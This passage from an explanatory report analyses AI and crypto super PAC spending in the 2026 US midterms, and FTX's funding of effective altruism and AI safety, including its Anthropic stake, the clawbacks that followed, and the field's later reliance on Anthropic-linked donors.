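Leading the Future, which AI investors and executives launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, openly copied this model. Andreessen Horowitz supports both networks. Leading the Future's other early donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The network had a leader from each party, as Fairshake's strategy required. Josh Vlasto, who was also Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist, had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt had worked on Mitt Romney's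 presidential campaign. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws.

OpenAI keeps its distance from the network. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs and that Brockman and his wife donate in a personal capacity. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law while Leading the Future was spending millions of dollars to keep Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary, the blueprint would write several state laws into federal law, including the RAISE Act.

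Crypto never had anything like Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with it, on condition that none of the money goes towards elections. Politicians who agree with an AI company that supports stricter rules can therefore count on some protection, while politicians sceptical of crypto in 2024 faced Fairshake's money with no industry money on their side.

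The two networks opposed each other in the Bores race, a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. As with Fairshake, some of the attack ads focused on another issue, in this case his former job at Palantir, rather than AI regulation. Palantir is a data company that works for the immigration authorities and was co-founded by Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but did not get an opponent of regulation in his place.

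Both networks then became more cautious. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but in late October Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He attributes their caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November 2026 results

Crypto super PACs spent about $170 million on the 2026 elections, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by Molly White, a writer and persistent critic of the industry. Fairshake and its affiliates accounted for $154.5 million of this. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the super PAC had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races.

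*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how likely Fairshake's candidate was to win. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was therefore 91%, close to Fairshake's own figure, but it was 56% in the competitive races, where money had a real chance of changing the result. Four-fifths of the races were safe, so Fairshake could have lost every competitive one and still reported a success rate of 80%. About half of its money went to the losing side, because the competitive races cost much more than the safe ones.

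Reuters found the same pattern the day after the election, when several races were still undecided. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reported 29 wins for Fairshake in 34 races, but only three of the six House candidates on whom it had spent $1 million or more had won.

Crypto groups' most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again and won. They had spent more than $40 million supporting his opponent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million attacking Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). In Wisconsin, their ally Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, also lost. Their main success in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where Senator Pete Ricketts, who had voted for the CLARITY Act, kept his seat after Fairshake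 spent about $13.5 million against his independent challenger, Dan Osborn. They did better in the primaries. By White's count, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners. Primary voters cannot choose by party, so advertising may have more influence on them.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, less than half as much as crypto super PACs. The competitive general election they spent the most on was the South Carolina Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending there at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

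Public First had mixed results too. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican House primary, but he lost in November. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

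Fairshake could campaign on other subjects in 2024 because few voters cared about crypto. Many voters in 2026 cared about AI, or at least about data centres, so an opponent could use the AI industry's spending as a line of attack. Crypto was losing the same advantage. Lang and Price report that some progressive candidates won their primaries partly by attacking rivals' ties to the crypto industry.

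### What the spending may have changed

The crypto industry is more optimistic. Fairshake's spokesman said it was proud to have helped Ricketts. Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, said shortly before the vote that the industry's position compared with two years earlier was "night and day", though he also expected Democrats to investigate Trump's crypto businesses. A reasonable argument for this optimism is that Fairshake wants votes in Congress, and a safe incumbent who receives its help can vote for a crypto bill just as well as the winner of a close race. If so, donating to likely winners was a sensible way to gain allies, even if it makes Fairshake's success rate meaningless.

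The defeats are also poor evidence that the money had no effect. Democrats did well across the country, while Fairshake spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats. Husted might have lost by more without crypto's help. Likewise, Brown's defeat in 2024 is weak evidence that the money worked. He lost Ohio by less than four points while Trump carried the state by eleven, and he may well have lost without Fairshake's $40 million. Measuring the effect would require comparing these races with similar ones in which the industry did not spend, or polling voters before and after the advertisements ran.

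Even a good estimate of the votes gained would miss the politicians who went easy on crypto because they feared being the next target. White thinks much of the industry's power came from this fear and that the election has reduced it. The evidence from Congress is mixed. The House passed the CLARITY Act in 2025 with dozens of Democratic votes. But the Senate blocked it in September 2026, seven weeks before the election, when Fairshake still had plenty of money to use against the senators who voted no.

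## FTX's money in effective altruism and AI safety

### Earning to give

Bankman-Fried gave to charity as well as to politicians, and he said charity was why he had gone into finance. As a student at MIT he met William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and was promoting a career plan called "earning to give". The reasoning was that someone who takes a job at a charity may only displace another good applicant, while a trader who donates half of a large salary can pay for several charity workers whom nobody else would have funded. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away much of his pay. In 2017 he worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, and then started Alameda, where several of the first employees came from the movement. He once described effective altruism as a way to "get filthy rich, for charity's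 sake", as Gizmodo recalled after the collapse.

Earning to give can also change how much risk seems reasonable. A second million dollars adds less to a person's own comfort than the first, so most people avoid betting everything they have. But a donor may think the second million does about as much good as the first, which makes any bet with a positive average return look worth taking. Bankman-Fried applied this reasoning even to extreme risks. In a 2022 podcast interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing. He said, with some caveats, that he would. Each round raises the average outcome by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that the world survives all ten is roughly one in 840.

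### Grants paid and grants promised

The FTX Foundation, which Bankman-Fried and his colleagues financed, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 with MacAskill as an adviser. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. FTX had previously set aside only about $18 million for charity. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* describes a list of 38 possible projects, including work on AI ethics and a new university. The fund especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

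By its own count, the fund had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022, worth about $132 million. About $20 million of this, or 15%, went to artificial intelligence. The fund had given more to work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million) and to effective altruism itself ($34 million). The 15% is only a rough guide to spending on AI safety, because some of the grants for effective altruism also helped people working on AI. Most of the AI grants were small. The fund had given more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and it usually approved their choices within three days. These people made 60 of the 76 AI grants.

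Later totals differ, partly because they count different things. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Another total published that autumn was $90 million, which counted money given. Some of the gap probably comes from grants that were awarded in full but due in instalments, though the lower figure may also have been out of date.

Bankman-Fried's family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, had promised $5 million to the news organisation ProPublica but had paid about a third of it when FTX failed. Fortune reported that the foundation then put the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. ProPublica later said it would return the $1.6 million it had received.

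### The Anthropic investment

FTX's largest payment to an organisation working on AI safety was a purchase of shares in Anthropic. In April 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, announced that it had raised $580 million in a round led by Bankman-Fried. Ellison and Singh also invested. FTX supplied $500 million of the total, which most accounts date to late 2021. Anthropic had raised $124 million in its only earlier round, so FTX had supplied about 70% of all the money the company had raised by then.

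Accounts of the stake's size also differ. It was 13.5% at first, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, and it shrank as Anthropic issued new shares to later investors. It was about 8% when the bankruptcy estate began selling, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The estate filed the terms of the first sale in court on 22 March 2024. About two months later, it sold the remaining 15 million shares at $30 each, for $452 million, Bitcoinist reported. The two sales brought in about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

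The same shares were worth about $35 billion just before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Grigera Naón reports that Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling. But their job was to raise cash for people who had lost their savings. Keeping the shares would have meant making another large bet with customers' money, and nobody could know in 2024 that it would pay off.

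FTX's $500 million investment bought equity, so adding it to the grants is misleading. FTX received non-voting shares that it could sell, and its estate did sell them. Counting the investment as a donation would raise FTX's apparent giving to AI work from about $20 million, the total in June 2022, to more than $500 million. The money did help a company that wanted to do safety research, but it was also meant for building large AI models, which a grant to an academic safety group would not have funded.

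### Resignations and repayments

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX's bankruptcy. The five signers, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, posted their resignation letter on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had funded the grants, as quoted in The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. They also warned that the fund would not honour many of its grant commitments, according to Gizmodo.

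Groups that had already received money risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law allows an estate to recover, or "claw back", what an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it filed, if the company got nothing of similar value in return. Good faith does not protect a charity, because it gave the company nothing in exchange for the gift. All of the Future Fund's grants fell within the two years. Anthropic was in a much safer position because FTX had received Anthropic shares for its money.

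The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2023 it agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The estate asked the court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022.

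FTX's collapse also hurt groups that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety at the time, paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it decided how to ration the remaining money. It also invited applications from groups that had lost FTX grants.

### Trust within the movement

In December 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists about FTX's collapse. Around half said it had given them concerns about the movement's norms, its central organisations or their leaders. Just over 30% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. But most still trusted its organisations, and average satisfaction with the community fell only a little. The survey probably understates the loss of trust, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer it.

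The longer-term damage is harder to measure. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the movement's reputation "took a hit", but its ideas are recovering in the technology circles that AI has made rich. Some people in those circles avoid the label. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Her 2017 wedding website described her and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, as excited about effective altruism. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, sees the denials as an attempt to escape association with Bankman-Fried.

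### What the fraud implies about AI risk

Defenders of AI safety work correctly reply to critics that a donor's crimes have no bearing on whether the arguments for AI risk are sound. Prominent scientists with no connection to FTX, such as Geoffrey Hinton, have also warned that advanced AI may be dangerous.

Cowen made a better objection after the collapse. He observed that hardly any of the people at the Future Fund, who studied threats to humanity's survival, had noticed the threat to their own fund. Most people cannot check a forecast about future AI for themselves, so they have to decide whose judgement to trust, and a bad mistake about one's own affairs is a reason for others to trust one's judgement less. How much less is debatable, because detecting fraud at an exchange takes different skills from understanding AI, and FTX's auditors and professional investors missed the fraud too.

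Some effective altruists had more warning than the investors did. Several early employees left Alameda in 2018 after clashing with Bankman-Fried over how he ran it. When the exchange collapsed, Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at Alameda, alleged on Twitter that Bankman-Fried had behaved very unethically in those years and that people in the movement had covered it up. In a comment below the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, Vaughan clarified that he was not alleging that the movement's leaders or the fund's staff had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures later hired a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known about it.

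Critics also blame effective altruism's ideas. Ellison testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing didn't work, and that the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good overall. Someone who thought this way, and who would bet the world on a 51% chance, could easily convince himself to spend customers' deposits. But MacAskill and others had warned in print against doing harm for the sake of a greater good, so Bankman-Fried was ignoring the movement's stated advice. He may also have wanted money and influence for ordinary reasons and used philosophy as an excuse. Either way, a movement that encourages people to make huge fortunes for charity has to expect some of them to break rules.

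The failures of governance are easier to establish, and they would have been failures even if FTX had been honest. Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation while he was a trustee of Effective Ventures, which received money from it. MacAskill advised the Future Fund and was also a trustee of Effective Ventures. The Future Fund screened grants for conflicts of interest, but nobody had a comparable role checking the donor on the recipients' behalf. Better checks might not have uncovered a fraud that the auditors had missed. Keeping reserves and not planning around one donor's promises would have protected recipients more reliably.

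### How opponents of AI regulation use the connection

Bankman-Fried became a standard example in attacks on AI safety advocates. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Commentators cited the episode as a second example, after FTX, of the movement's bad judgement. In 2025 the newsletter From the New World made the link to policy more directly when it alleged an "SBF strategy".

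By September 2026 Anthropic had become the main target. A commentary on the conservative site HotAir was titled *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026). The financial claim has some basis, since much of Anthropic's early money came from FTX, but the spiritual claim gets the order of events wrong. Shultz, a critic of the company, cites a New York Times investigation that traced the involvement of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in effective altruism back to 2008, when Bankman-Fried was still at school. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic at the start of 2021, before FTX invested.

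Shultz thinks effective altruism lets rich people convince themselves that they know better than everyone else where their money should go, and that Anthropic's listing has given many more people the means to act on that belief. His complaint has less to do with regulation, and it does not depend on FTX because it would apply to an honest donor as much as to Bankman-Fried.

None of these attacks shows that a particular AI rule is bad. A requirement to report security incidents, for example, has the same costs and benefits whether or not its supporters once received FTX grants. The connection matters more when supporters ask the public to rely on their judgement or do not disclose who pays them.

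### Whether AI safety now depends on Anthropic

Anthropic's listing has created a much larger pool of charitable money than FTX ever promised. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's fund, its employees' pledges and the shares it adds to match those pledges were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November 2026. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but that pledge is not legally binding and they have not settled on recipients. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

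No one knows yet how much of this money will go to AI safety, so it is too early to say that the field depends on it. The field's older sources of money are also partly tied to Anthropic's success. AI safety's largest established funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to AI safety, invested in Anthropic in the same round as Bankman-Fried.

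Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme, so the new money will come from thousands of people, and no one donor could cut off the field as Bankman-Fried did. But nearly all of them hold the same stock. By Canelakes's figures, the commitments lost $12 billion in value when the share price fell over the first three days of trading. A crash would be less damaging than FTX's in one respect. Because donors are giving away shares they own, charities that had already sold them would have little reason to fear clawbacks.

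Anthropic's money also creates a conflict of interest that FTX's did not, because FTX had no AI models for its grantees to assess. A safety group that gets most of its income from Anthropic's employees may have to say publicly whether Anthropic's next model is safe to release, and its donors' wealth will depend partly on the answer.
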